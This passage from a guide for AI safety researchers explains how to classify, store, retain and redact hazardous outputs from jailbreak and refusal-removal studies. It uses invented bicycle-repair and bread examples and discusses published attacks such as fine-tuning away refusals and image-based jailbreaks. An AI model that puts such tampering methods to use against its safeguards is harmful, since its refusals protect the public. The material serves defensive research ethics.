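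An output is less hazardous when the information in it is already public. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026), a paper on screening DNA orders, recommends starting with well-known protein toxins, because further variants add minimal information hazard when the open literature already documents the biology. The reviewer should check that the same content is public at the same level of detail, since a textbook chapter on a subject does not make a worked procedure public. Selecting from public information can also add hazard by drawing attention to the most dangerous parts, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

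The last property, combination, explains how a true and public fact can become sensitive. Step-by-step instructions for a hazardous process can consist entirely of published facts and still be sensitive because they put those facts in order. Li and colleagues think a model with a high WMDP score may not know that order. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly warns that AI models and biological tools may together have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test them separately.

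Reviewers therefore have to assess outputs in groups as well as individually. They need to group all the answers to one prompt, and also the answers to prompts that cover successive steps. They also need to classify the collection as a whole, because a thousand harmful requests with compliant answers could serve as fine-tuning data even if no single answer contained anything useful.

### How biological data proposals compare

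Several recent proposals grade biological material by hazard, but they differ in which of these properties they use. The most detailed, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to what an AI model could learn from the data. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data that would teach a model general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The highest level, BDL-4, covers data on how variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known ones.

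Bloomfield and colleagues base this criterion on experiments in which models trained without viral data did worse on viral tasks. They acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will thrive using only genetic sequences, not the laboratory measurements that the upper levels restrict. If that becomes common, the levels will need revision.

*BioTIER* grades questions by their impact on biosecurity, their potential for misuse and how necessary the answers are for science. It divides its 542 prompts into 249 that models should never answer for general users, 149 for verified scientists and 144 that models should always answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) grades AI capabilities by a combination of how useful they are for misuse, how accessible they are and how serious the consequences could be. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from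 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, sets risk levels for tools and pairs them with checks on the user.

All these schemes consider severity. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal considers availability indirectly, since it would govern only newly created data and lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, when sharing saves lives. Neither their levels nor the *BioTIER* sets consider correctness. That is understandable for laboratory measurements and for questions, but neither scheme can be applied unchanged to model outputs, because a confident and detailed answer may be invented.

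Bloomfield and colleagues' experience with rules transfers better. They criticise older policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because vague standards lead people to treat similar cases differently. Their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase, and they admit that much work remains to make the definitions objective. A team sorting outputs will have the same trouble with a word like "specific". It can reduce this by agreeing on tests such as "gives at least one quantity" or "puts two or more steps in order", and trying them on a pilot batch before the full run.

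### Sorting 4,800 outputs

The following study and its numbers are invented. A developer has trained an open-weight model to refuse questions about bicycle repair, and a team wants to know whether the refusals survive fine-tuning. The team treats complete and correct instructions for a bicycle repair as hazardous. It writes 240 prompts: 120 about mending scooters, which serve as the proxy task, 80 that ask for a short answer about bicycles, and 40 that ask for full bicycle repair instructions.

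It tests five model states: the released model, the same model after short and after long fine-tuning, and a version with an extra defence, before and after the long fine-tuning. Taking four samples of each prompt in each state gives 20 outputs per prompt, or 4,800 across the 240 prompts. Of these, 2,400 are scooter answers, 1,600 are short bicycle answers and 800 are long bicycle answers. If every prompt had asked for a full bicycle repair, the team would have six times as many long answers to handle.

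The scooter answers are harmless whatever they contain, so they go into the open class. A program then labels 1,360 of the 2,400 bicycle outputs as refusals, empty replies or incoherent text. Two readers check a random 136 of these and find two that refuse and then explain the repair anyway. At that rate the whole group would contain about 20, so they read the other 1,224 and find 17 more. That leaves 1,341 bicycle outputs for the open class and 1,059 that need a specialist.

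Two bicycle mechanics grade the 1,059 answers separately. They agree that 590 are too general to use, that 311 are specific but incomplete or no better than an ordinary manual, and that 118 are complete and either correct or possibly correct. They disagree about 40, which stay in the highest class until a third mechanic, who neither wrote the prompts nor fine-tuned the model, decides. She leaves 22 there and moves 18 down. The mechanics then read the answers to each prompt side by side and find that, for nine prompts, several partial answers together describe a full repair, so they move those 31 answers up.

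| Class | Contents | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Scooter answers, refusals, empty or incoherent text | 3,741 |
| General | Bicycle answers with no usable detail | 590 |
| Limited | Specific answers that are partial or widely available | 298 |
| Restricted | Complete answers, and partial ones that complete each other | 171 |

Each class then gets its own storage rules, and the collection as a whole gets the rules for the restricted class.

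How a team settles disagreements between reviewers has a large effect on which outputs it restricts. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20% of hazardous outputs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If the team restricts any output that at least one reviewer flags, it misses 0.8% of the hazardous outputs and restricts 14% of the harmless ones. If a majority decides, it misses about 10% and wrongly restricts less than 1%. Li and colleagues used the single-flag rule for WMDP, dropping any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. That rule is sensible for text that cannot be withdrawn after publication. However, reviewers with similar training often miss the same things, so the true miss rate would be higher than 0.8%.

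The stricter rule restricts too much, so researchers should be able to challenge it. For government decisions about data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a neutral arbiter, a guaranteed deadline and a right of appeal. A small team can approximate this by naming someone outside the project, ideally a specialist with no stake in its publication, to answer challenges within, say, two weeks.

The team needs to consider very few of the 4,800 outputs for print, because the paper's main evidence is a table of counts by class and model state, which covers every output without quoting any. Examples only have to show what the labels mean. The team draws 12 outputs at random (four refusals, four incoherent replies and four general answers) and prints one of each kind after a last check that the three are harmless together. The printed examples are less hazardous than the answers in the limited and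 restricted classes, so the caption should give the size of those classes and say that the examples exclude them.

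## Storing generated text and limiting who can read it

The invented bicycle study put 171 of its 4,800 outputs in the restricted class only after a program and several mechanics had gone through the outputs. By then, ordinary research software would have copied every output several times. A team therefore has to decide where outputs will go before it generates any, and treat all of them as restricted until it has sorted them.

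### Where the copies go

Suppose the team took no precautions with an answer that describes a complete repair. The inference server, the program that runs the model, passes the answer to a test script, which writes it to a results file. The server also writes the answer to its own log because someone has turned on detailed logging to trace a fault. The script sends a sample of outputs to an experiment tracker, an online service for comparing the settings and scores of different runs. A researcher then displays the answer in a notebook, a document that holds code and its results, and the notebook program saves the answer in both the document and an automatic recovery file.

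The team sends the 2,400 bicycle outputs for scoring to a hosted model judge, a language model on another company's computers. That company may keep the requests for a time. The judge's comments, which quote the answers, go into the team's score file. One researcher pastes an answer into the team chat to ask whether step four is right. Another asks a coding assistant to fix a plotting script. The assistant opens the results file to check the column layout and sends what it reads to the company that runs its model, while a history of the session stays on the laptop. Overnight, backup software makes two copies of everything on the team's own machines.

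The table counts the copies of this one answer and of all the outputs in the run. The numbers are invented.

| Place | Copies of this answer | Copies in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Results file | 1 | 4,800 |
| Inference server's log | 1 | 4,800 |
| Experiment tracker | 1 | 100 |
| Notebook and its recovery file | 2 | 40 |
| Judge company's records | 1 | 2,400 |
| Judge's comments in the score file | 1 | 2,400 |
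| Team chat | 1 | 3 |
| Coding assistant: company's records and laptop history | 2 | 400 |
| Two backups of the team's machines | 12 | 24,480 |
| Total | 22 | 39,423 |

If the team deletes the results file, 21 copies of the answer remain. Four are on other companies' computers, and the team can only ask those companies to delete them. The count excludes screenshots, crash reports, folders that synchronise with a home computer, and drafts of the paper. Few outputs are copied this widely, but all 171 restricted answers went to the judge, so at least ten copies of each exist.

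The team could easily have prevented 21,600 of these copies, including backups, by turning off the server's log and the judge's comments.

### From a separate store to a leak procedure

The most important control is a controlled store for hazardous generations, separate from the ordinary project files. British universities run something similar for research on terrorism. *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities*, guidance from their representative body, Universities UK, recommends keeping such material on a designated university server rather than on personal computers. Only the researcher who deposited a document can open it, and researchers do not exchange files from the store. The ethics officer who oversees the store sees only document titles and researchers' names. The University of Essex gives each registered project a secure drive, and staff must scan paper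 documents and then destroy the originals.

These arrangements mainly protect researchers from suspicion, because most of the documents are already public. A store for model outputs also has to protect the public from text that may be new, so a password alone is not enough. Several people usually need access, since two graders have to see the same answer. Titles should be codes, for the same reason that Marshall and colleagues identified one hazardous theme only by a code.

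The test script should write generated text directly to the store and send only settings and scores to the tracker. Coding assistants should run under an account that has no permission to open the store, which is more reliable than telling them not to open it. They can work on a dummy file with the same columns and invented text.

After sorting the outputs, the team can move the open class to ordinary project files and the general class to a folder that only team members can open. The limited and restricted classes stay in the store, along with the complete set of 4,800. Fewer people can read the restricted class than the limited one.

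Each reader's name goes on a list with a reason for access and an end date. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives examples of controls that companies in other industries apply to auditors, including temporary accounts that are disabled automatically, access limited to what a role requires, and separation of duties. In the bicycle study, two mechanics would see the 1,059 answers they grade, and the third would see the 40 disputed ones. The researcher who fine-tuned the model doesn't need to see any of the answers. The person who approves new readers should not have access to the text.

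The list of people with access should include any outside the institution. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of what models retain from harmful training, used two outside workers whose labelling task exposed them to harmful requests. The instructions let the workers take breaks or skip items, and restricted reuse or disclosure of the prompts.

Encryption makes the files unreadable without a key. Someone other than the store's administrator, such as the university's information security office, should hold that key, so that neither a thief who takes a disk nor an administrator who copies a backup can read the files. For restricted answers, the office can split the key so that two people have to act together to decrypt them. Encryption doesn't protect a file while a reader has it open. The office should keep a spare key in a safe, because the data can't be recovered without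 one.

An access log records who opened which file and when. Readers should not be able to edit it, and it should contain only file codes, because a log that included the text would also need protecting. Logging does not stop careless or dishonest readers, but it can reveal them if someone checks the log. In a small project, comparing the log with the list of readers once a month takes a few minutes.

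Most of the team needs only the scores. A scoring script can run inside the store, pass each answer to a judge model on the same machine, and return a table of codes and labels. The script should accept only labels from a fixed list, such as "refusal" or "specific", and discard anything else the judge writes. Error messages can still expose the answers, because many programs print the text that made them fail.

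Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) likewise separate judging from access to raw outputs in *MECHAUDIT-40*, a study of 40 ways to attack language models. They acknowledge that automated judgments still contain errors, so people check some of the labels by hand, with only the context they need to decide. In the bicycle study, only checking by hand uncovered the 19 repairs that the program had mislabelled.

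The team should agree in advance on a procedure and a contact person for accidental sharing, because someone will eventually paste an answer into the wrong window. Whoever notices the mistake removes the message or disables the link, then tells the contact, identifying the answer by its file's code and never quoting the text. The contact lists the people and services that received the answer and asks each to delete it. If the answer entered a shared code repository, it has to be removed from the earlier versions the repository keeps as well as from the latest one.

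The contact also records the answer's class and whether anyone outside the project saw it. If a restricted answer has become public, the institution has to decide whether to warn the model's developer or the authorities. The University of Cambridge, in its *Guidelines for the storage and handling of security-sensitive research material*, asks staff to tell their head of department about even accidental access. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty, since people who fear punishment may hide a leak until it has spread.

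### Tampered weights belong in the store

The store should also hold the tampered weights, the fine-tuning data and the prompts, because anyone who found them in an ordinary folder could generate the restricted answers again.

Copies of model weights can accumulate as easily as copies of text. Fine-tuning software often saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. If it saved ten during each of the bicycle study's three fine-tuning runs, the team would have 30 tampered models instead of three. Some experiment trackers can upload checkpoints along with the scores. Some fine-tuning methods also store their changes in a small separate file called an adapter. Anyone who has the adapter can combine it with the public weights to recreate the tampered model, even if the adapter is only a hundredth of the model's size.

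Retraining a tampered model to refuse again does not make it safe to remove from restricted storage. Yang and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same safety training, but first trained one of them on 1,000 harmful examples. Both then refused harmful requests about equally often. When the researchers fine-tuned both on harmful examples, the copy with the earlier harmful training began to comply sooner. They found this in Qwen1.5 models of three sizes, with three training runs for each.

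The experiment covers one family of fairly small models. Its result matters less for studies that only remove refusals, because an attacker who can fine-tune the retrained model could fine-tune the public original instead and lose little. It matters more when the harmful training also gave the model new knowledge, as with the biology model that OpenAI built from internal data, because that knowledge may remain after the refusals return. In either case, a team has little reason to reuse a tampered checkpoint for ordinary work when it can download the original again.

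### Deleting or keeping

Researchers differ on whether to keep generated text after a study ends. Guo and colleagues keep raw harmful requests, raw outputs and modified checkpoints in a controlled partition, and release derived measurements, checksums and harmless examples. Yang and colleagues also keep full harmful outputs under controlled access, and recommend that research environments have retention procedures. In *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, a paper about a jailbreak, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) promise not to share their results outside the author team and to remove harmful outputs as soon as the research ends.

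None of the three ethics statements gives a date. "After the research concludes" could mean the day the authors submit the paper, the day it is published, or the day the grant ends. Without an end date, a controlled partition may still exist after the people who know what it contains have left.

Deleting generated text prevents it from leaking only if every copy is deleted. If backups expire after 90 days, a promise to delete immediately takes three months to carry out. Destroying the encryption key is faster because it makes all the encrypted backups unreadable at once, but it doesn't remove copies in chat messages or in the records of the company that runs the judge model.

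The argument for keeping outputs is that other people may need to check the scores. Souly and colleagues had to generate full responses themselves before they could check the published bomb example. With the original outputs, a checker can examine the text the authors scored and apply a better measure if one appears later. Deletion also removes the evidence in a dispute about misconduct, so an author should not be the only person who can order it.

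Both arguments are weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones, because other people can generate similar answers after the originals are gone. The expert grades are harder to replace. A record of which answers a specialist judged correct is as useful to someone who wants working instructions as it is to someone checking the results. The team can keep grades and answers in separate encrypted files, linked only by codes, so that a thief would need both.

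Some universities and funders have research-integrity rules that require researchers to keep the data behind a publication for several years, and a promise to delete everything immediately could break them. A team should check these rules before promising deletion in a paper.

The following schedule would suit many projects that have no stricter rule to follow.

| Material | Keep until | Afterwards |
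|---|---|---|
| Stray copies in logs, notebooks and caches | One week after scoring | Delete |
| Tampered weights, adapters and checkpoints | Acceptance of the paper | Delete, but keep the settings and fine-tuning data in the store |
| Limited and restricted outputs, grades, prompts, settings and fine-tuning data | Twelve months after publication | Delete, or renew for one year at a time |
| Labels without text, counts, checksums and access logs | The end of the institution's normal period for research data | Follow the institution's rules |

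Keeping the outputs for twelve months gives other researchers time to read the paper, question a result and arrange a check. It is also short enough that someone who worked on the project will probably still be there to delete the files. There is no evidence that exactly twelve months is best. The team can delete the weights earlier because it can rebuild a close match from the settings and data. If a study's main claim depends on one particular tampered model, the team should keep that model as long as the outputs.

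The project lead should propose each deletion or renewal, and someone outside the project, such as the chair of the ethics committee, should approve it. A lead who decides alone could delete text that would expose an error, or keep hazardous text for years because it might be useful. The store's administrator then deletes the text, checks the deletion against the list of places where copies were made, and records the date. Any open inquiry into the paper suspends the schedule. If an integrity rule requires keeping the text for ten years, the institution can keep one encrypted copy with no regular readers and hold the key itself. Before the experiment starts, an independent researcher without an ethics committee can ask an outside colleague to take on the approval role.

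### Laws on possession and transfer

In some countries, keeping or sending hazardous text can be a crime. The laws vary, so a team should ask its institution's lawyers before generating anything. One British law and one American regulation illustrate the main problems.

In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it over the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. A person who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the Act's examples include academic research. The list is not exhaustive, so an evaluator at a company or working alone could argue that safety testing is a reasonable excuse, but would have less certainty than a university researcher.

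Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, argues in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) that the section applies to information obtained from generative AI and to possession of a model specially adapted to provide attack-planning information. He adds that possession of a whole model may be hard to prove, given how people currently access such models. Possession would be easier to prove against a team with tampered weights on its own server. A model that has merely stopped refusing requests may not count as "specially adapted", but one fine-tuned on weapons material might. This is Hall's interpretation of the Act, not a court ruling.

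Universities UK notes that prosecutors have sometimes relied on material that people had accumulated on personal computers, and that police cannot always tell at once whether such a collection is for research. Files in a registered store with a dated project description are easier to explain than the same files on a laptop. The research excuse depends on purpose, so a team that keeps outputs after the project ends should write down what research they are still needed for.

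Sending the text to someone else may be riskier than keeping it. Universities UK warns that academic research is not a defence under a separate law, the Terrorism Act 2006, which covers the dissemination of terrorist publications and defines them very widely. The University of Edinburgh describes the offence as disseminating such publications to encourage others to engage in terrorism. A researcher who shows an answer to a grader is not doing that, so the legal risk of ordinary grading is probably low. Still, having graders read answers inside the store is simpler than emailing the answers to them.

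Withholding text can also change its legal status under US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, regulates the export of certain technology, including technical information. Section 734.8 of its regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Under a note to that section, such results become subject to the regulations once the researchers decide to keep them restricted, provided they are otherwise within the regulations' scope.

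A team that publishes its scores and withholds its most dangerous outputs has made this kind of decision about them. Most of the outputs will not matter, because a vague or wrong answer is unlikely to contain controlled technology, but a correct and detailed answer about making a controlled item might. Technology that is subject to the regulations does not always need a licence. That depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient, so the team should find out whether it needs one before giving a foreign collaborator access.

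If a sponsor can restrict what researchers publish, the exemption generally does not apply until the restriction ends. The sponsor may still check that a paper does not accidentally reveal the sponsor's confidential information. Researchers who voluntarily submit a draft to the US government for review keep the exemption if they release the work in line with that review.

Under section 734.18, storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if the owner uses end-to-end encryption that meets BIS's standard and does not intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo. With end-to-end encryption, the storage company cannot read the files, so a cloud service that holds its customers' keys would probably not qualify.

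## Masking, shortening and paraphrasing example outputs

Once a team has put its outputs in a controlled store, it has to decide whether to print any of them in the paper. Often it doesn't need to. For instance, an example adds no support to a claim about how often a tampered model complies, which rests on a count. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025), which presents an attack on open-weight models, suggests documenting such work with dataset identifiers, scores and aggregate outcomes instead of collections of harmful answers. It reserves redacted text and controlled access for cases where someone has to verify individual responses.

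An example is more useful when readers would struggle to picture a category from its name. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and scored the reasoning and the answer separately. They call it a "leak" when the answer looks safe but the reasoning before it contains harmful material, and an "escape" when the reasoning looks harmless but the answer is harmful. One short example of each makes the difference easy to grasp. When a transcript contains a leak, an author who redacts only the final answer would still print the harmful reasoning.

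Some examples need no redaction. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes "pruned" models, from which the researchers had removed selected weights. After harmful fine-tuning, these models often wrote numbered steps that used the right vocabulary but had only vague content. If a specialist confirms that such an answer is empty, a paper can print it in full. Masking it would mislead readers into assuming that the masks covered real instructions.

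An author who wants an example mainly to convey how alarming a result is should probably leave it out.

### One recipe, five methods

Suppose, as an invented case, that a developer trained a model to refuse questions about bread and about houseplants, and a team removed the refusals by fine-tuning. Asked for a bread recipe, the tampered model writes:

> Here is how to make a white loaf. (1) Mix 500 g of strong white flour, 10 g of salt, 7 g of dried yeast and 320 ml of warm water. (2) Knead the dough for 10 minutes. (3) Cover it and leave it for an hour. (4) Shape it, put it in a tin and leave it for another 40 minutes. (5) Bake it at 220 °C for 30 minutes.

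Two bakers confirm that the recipe works, and the team treats it as secret. It could start by masking the nine figures:

> Here is how to make a white loaf. (1) Mix [amount] of strong white flour, [amount] of salt, [amount] of dried yeast and [amount] of warm water. (2) Knead the dough for [time]. (3) Cover it and leave it for [time]. (4) Shape it, put it in a tin and leave it for another [time]. (5) Bake it at [temperature] for [time].

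The masked recipe keeps the model's own wording, so readers can see that the model complied and how detailed its answer was, but not whether the figures were right. If the model had specified 100 g of salt, the loaf would be inedible, but the masked text would be the same. The masked recipe is still useful because the ingredients and the order of the steps are intact, and anyone who has baked before could supply the figures.

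Masking quantities also removes a difference that graders rely on. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) uses a harm scale from 0 to 5. An answer with several concrete steps scores 3 if it lacks a critical piece such as the quantities, while a detailed guide that a novice could follow scores 5. After masking, readers can't tell the two apart, so the caption has to give the score from before masking.

The team could mask much more:

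> Here is how to make a white loaf. (1) Mix [four ingredients with amounts]. (2) [Action and time]. (3) [Two actions and a time]. (4) [Three actions and a time]. (5) [Action, temperature and time].

A novice could not bake from this version. But the authors wrote most of its text, and readers have to trust that the placeholders describe what they replaced. A separate check is needed to see whether someone could work out the hidden words from those that remain.

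Cutting the output after its opening is quicker:

> Here is how to make a white loaf. (1) Mix [authors cut the rest]

The cut version quotes enough of the output to show that the model began to comply, and it reveals almost nothing hazardous. It doesn't show whether the model finished the recipe, switched to refusing or drifted off topic. It would also hide that some of the pruned models' answers stopped before reaching any usable content. The team should cut every example at the same point, such as the tenth word, so that it can't choose the most incriminating place in each. A reasoning model's output may open with its reasoning, so the team has to check that the opening contains no harmful material.

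The third method is to paraphrase the answer:

> The model told the user to combine flour, salt, yeast and water, work the dough, let it rise twice and bake it in a hot oven.

A paraphrase is easy to read and omits the figures without leaving visible gaps. However, it still gives the whole approach, which in Bostrom's terms is an idea hazard. It can also add information. The model's output gave no reason for leaving the dough alone, but the paraphrase adds that the dough rises. A specialist who paraphrases a muddled answer may tidy it up without noticing, so that readers get a clearer method than the model produced and overestimate the model's ability.

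A description of structure reports what kinds of content the answer has and leaves out the content:

> The model complied and gave five numbered steps without a warning. It named four ingredients with an amount for each, and gave four times and one temperature. Two bakers judged the answer complete and correct.

Nobody could bake from this description, but it is the only edited version that includes the bakers' judgement of whether the recipe was right. Without that judgement, readers would learn little more than the answer's length. They have to take the whole description on trust, and it can make an empty answer sound substantial, because "five numbered steps" is accurate even when the steps are vague.

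Finally, the team can substitute the same model's answer on a harmless topic. In this example, bread is the secret and houseplants are harmless:

> Here is how to repot a houseplant. (1) Water it an hour beforehand. (2) Put fresh compost in a pot about 3 cm wider than the old one. (3) Lift the plant out, set it in the new pot and fill the gaps with compost. (4) Water it again.

Readers can check every word of the substitute. It shows that fine-tuning removed the refusal about houseplants, because the developer had trained the model to refuse that subject too. If the original model had always answered questions about houseplants, the substitute would show nothing about tampering. The substitute is also weak evidence about bread, because a model may know a great deal about plants and nothing about baking. This limitation matters most in studies like *Deep Ignorance*, where the safeguard is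 the model's lack of knowledge about one subject.

| Version | Does it show compliance? | Does it show correctness? | Could someone bake from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Yes | Yes, to a baker | Yes |
| Figures masked | Yes | Only for the ingredients and order | Yes, with some experience |
| Nearly everything masked | Yes, in outline | No | Not a novice |
| Cut after the opening | Only that the model began to comply | No | No |
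| Paraphrase | On the authors' word | No | Yes, with some experience |
| Description of structure | On the authors' word | On the bakers' word | No |
| Substitute | For houseplants | For houseplants | No |

None of the edited versions lets a reader confirm that the whole recipe is correct. This is hard to avoid, because the details needed to check a method are largely the ones needed to use it. For a dangerous answer, a sensible approach is to quote the opening, describe the structure of the rest and report the specialists' grade. Readers can then see from the quotation that the model didn't refuse, and from the grade whether specialists judged the recipe correct.

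### Masking by machine

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mask the example outputs in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*. They used a specially altered image to attack four models that accept both pictures and text, and printed sample answers to prompts from five public benchmarks. They told GPT-4o to replace only harmful words or short phrases in the answers with a "MASKED" placeholder, then reviewed the results by hand. The prompts stay visible, and the masking rules exempt any word in an answer that also appears in its prompt.

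Keeping the prompts makes sense here because they come from public benchmarks, and readers need them to see what the model agreed to do. Kim and colleagues say that their masked examples let others verify the models' behaviour independently. The examples show that the models stopped refusing, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers were useful. One reply to a bomb-making request has seven steps, but its visible words include "buy", "mix" and "add", which are just as common in harmless instructions, so a reader cannot tell whether the masks hide a working method or nonsense.

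The printed examples include both over-masking and under-masking. One prompt asks how a company could use child labour without regulators noticing, and the answer masks what is evidently a phrase repeated from the prompt, although the rules exempt it. This withholds information from the reader and protects nobody. An answer about forging identity documents has only two placeholders, and the remaining words still describe the whole method. The method is crude, so the lapse probably did no harm, but the same lapse in an answer about a weapon could be serious.

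The instruction to GPT-4o may explain some of these errors. It asks for harmful words and short phrases, which suits insults, where a single word can cause most of the harm. In step-by-step instructions, the harm may come from a combination of words that are each harmless alone. A redactor working on text that could enable harm needs to look for quantities, named materials, conditions and the order of steps, and to check whether the remaining text still forms a plan.

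Kim and colleagues give no error rate for their procedure, and even a low one could matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that an answer contains 20 sensitive details and a redactor misses each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The redactor would catch all 20 in only 36% of answers. If a human reviewer then found 90% of the missed details, about one answer in ten would still show at least one. That rate might be tolerable for insults, but not for restricted answers.

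Automatic checks can also miss over-masking. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) studied a system that shortens ordinary answers by leaving parts out. Of 300 omissions reviewed, 65% were harmful, apparently because they removed something the reader needed. A small language model judged the missing content recoverable in about nine in ten of the harmful omissions, and it separated harmful from acceptable omissions barely better than chance. A revised system reduced the harmful share to about 10% in later tests. These figures don't carry over to redaction, because the texts contained nothing hazardous and the aim was brevity. But they suggest that a person should compare the masked text with the original to find unnecessary losses as well as details the masking missed.

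Another problem with GPT-4o is that it runs on a company's servers, so the company receives every answer in full before it is masked. This matters little for insults and crude advice, but for a restricted answer it creates the kind of outside copy that the controlled store is meant to prevent. A team can instead run an open-weight model inside the store, though a smaller model may mask less accurately. It can also mask by hand, since automation saves almost no work when a paper prints only three examples.

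If a team uses a model to mask text, it should check that the model changed nothing else. A language model may correct a spelling, drop a sentence or reword a clumsy phrase as it copies. A short program can confirm that the words outside the masks appear in the original in the same order, and that text is missing only where there is a mask.

### DoubtProbe's redacted release

Automation is more attractive when a team releases a whole set of outputs. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that screens prompts for jailbreaks. Their repository includes saved outputs from their main experiments, with harmful replies "minimally redacted where needed". They want reviewers to inspect typical outcomes and verify the results without receiving reusable instructions.

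This gives readers much more to work with than a few chosen examples, because they can look for patterns, repeat the counts and find cases that the paper does not discuss. However, Yin and colleagues say only that they redact harmful operational content, without explaining who decided which passages were operational, or how. A reader who applies a new scoring method to the redacted replies may also get lower harm scores because details are missing. A release of this kind should therefore include the score each reply received before redaction.

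The case studies in the paper's appendix replace most of the harmful outputs with a one-sentence description and the word "REDACTED". One, for example, describes the undefended model as following a template and producing a step-by-step harmful plan. Describing the structure of such an answer is a safe way to present it, but the term "minimally redacted" would lead readers to expect the model's own words with a few gaps.

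Readers have some reason to trust these descriptions. Yin and colleagues had three experts label 50 responses for each type of attack, and told them to judge whether a response gave material help, since "a non-empty answer is not automatically harmful". GPT-4o, which scored the attacks in the main experiments, agreed with the experts' majority label 98.3% of the time. This agreement supports the label "harmful" but does not show that each plan would have worked.

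Some of the redaction is inconsistent. In one case study, the descriptions of four outputs are marked "REDACTED", but the description of a fifth, nearly identical output is not. The appendix also withholds parts of several prompts, but the repository includes the inputs for the same experiments, which may contain the missing words. An author who redacts a passage in a paper should search the code and data for copies of it.

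The parts that Yin and colleagues left visible let readers catch an error. In the first case study, a table records that one version of the defence let a prompt through and that the model answered it, but the detailed record below the table gives that version's final output as "BLOCKED". One of the two must be wrong. Readers can spot the conflict only because the researchers printed these harmless decisions instead of redacting the whole record.

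### HarmCheck

The fullest general advice on printing harmful text comes from research on hate speech and misinformation. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in their natural language processing (NLP) paper *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, consider both the people who work with such text and those who read about it. In their checklist, HarmCheck, they ask authors to write a short statement about the steps they took.

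The advice on handling has five parts:

- Brief the team on the aims and likely risks before work starts, and include someone with experience or study earlier projects closely.
- Check in regularly, with both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback.
- Limit exposure, for instance by building software with dummy data and using methods that need fewer human labels.
- Support people with psychological help, or direct them to university or public services if the laboratory cannot pay for it.
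- Debrief everyone at the end about the expected effect of the research and any problems that came up.

Most of this applies unchanged to tampering research. In the bicycle study, two mechanics each read 1,059 answers, and people who read that many answers about self-harm or torture would need breaks and someone to talk to. Kirk and colleagues also mention masking harmful words for annotators, but warn that it may interfere with their work. Masking would usually prevent specialists from assessing enabling text, because they need to see details such as quantities to judge them.

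For publication, they recommend four techniques: preview, distance, disclaim and respect. Preview means putting a clear content warning at least a page before the first example. Distance means making it obvious that the words are not the authors' own, for instance with grey type, a watermark, or placeholders such as "IDENTITY" and "SLUR". Disclaim means correcting false claims where they appear and, where possible, naming their source. Respect means removing personal details and keeping slurs to a minimum. They add that the safest course is to give no harmful examples, although writers sometimes need them to make a precise argument.

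One of their worked cases is a study of an image collection that contained pornography and racist material. The researchers took turns handling the worst material, blurred the pictures they published, and placed them in an appendix after a blank page. Another case is a study of online rumours that used an abstract example instead of a real rumour in one figure. This resembles a description of structure, and it worked because readers needed to understand how people respond to a rumour, not the rumour's content.

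HarmCheck doesn't settle how to handle text that enables harm. Kirk and colleagues mainly cover discrimination, toxicity and misinformation, and say that illegal content such as terrorist material probably needs further safeguards. They identify three groups at risk: the people the data describes, the people who handle it and the people who read the research. These groups don't include people whom a reader might attack using a method printed in a paper.

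Several of the presentation techniques fail for enabling text, and disclaiming can make the text more dangerous. Grey type and warnings do not stop someone from copying a recipe. Placeholders protect people well when the harm lies in a slur or a named group, but a recipe with its nouns removed may still show the order of the steps. Disclaiming, which prints the truth beside a false statement, protects readers from a false claim about vaccines, but correcting a wrong quantity in a hazardous method completes the method. In that case, authors should report that the answer contained an error without saying where.

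### Marking the authors' edits

Readers can judge an edited example only if they can distinguish text the researchers removed from text the model never wrote. An ellipsis is a poor mark because models also use ellipses. Square brackets are better, but models write those too. In two of the answers Kim and colleagues print, the masks sit inside square brackets from the model's own web links. Before choosing a mark, a team should search its outputs for the symbol and pick another if it appears.

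The mark should also show what kind of content was removed. Kim and colleagues use one placeholder for everything, so a reader can't tell a chemical from a swear word. Li, Hou and colleagues are more informative, stating in brackets that they omitted, for example, ingredients or assembly steps. They are less clear when they put a bracketed summary of a model's reasoning inside quotation marks, next to real quotations. A summary should go outside the quotation marks, and it should not list the practical considerations the model worked through, because that list can serve as an outline of the method.

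A small set of marks covers most cases:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [removed: amount] | The model gave an amount and the authors took it out |
| [cut: several steps] | The answer continued and the authors stopped quoting |
| [model's own blank] | The model wrote a placeholder or left a space |
| [output ends] | The model stopped by itself |
| [length limit] | The test stopped the model before it had finished |

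The stated length of any removed text should be approximate, since an exact count of words or letters can help someone guess what was there. The caption should say how the team chose the example, how long the full answer was, what grade it received before editing, and whether a person or a program made the edits. It should also mention any translation or spelling correction.

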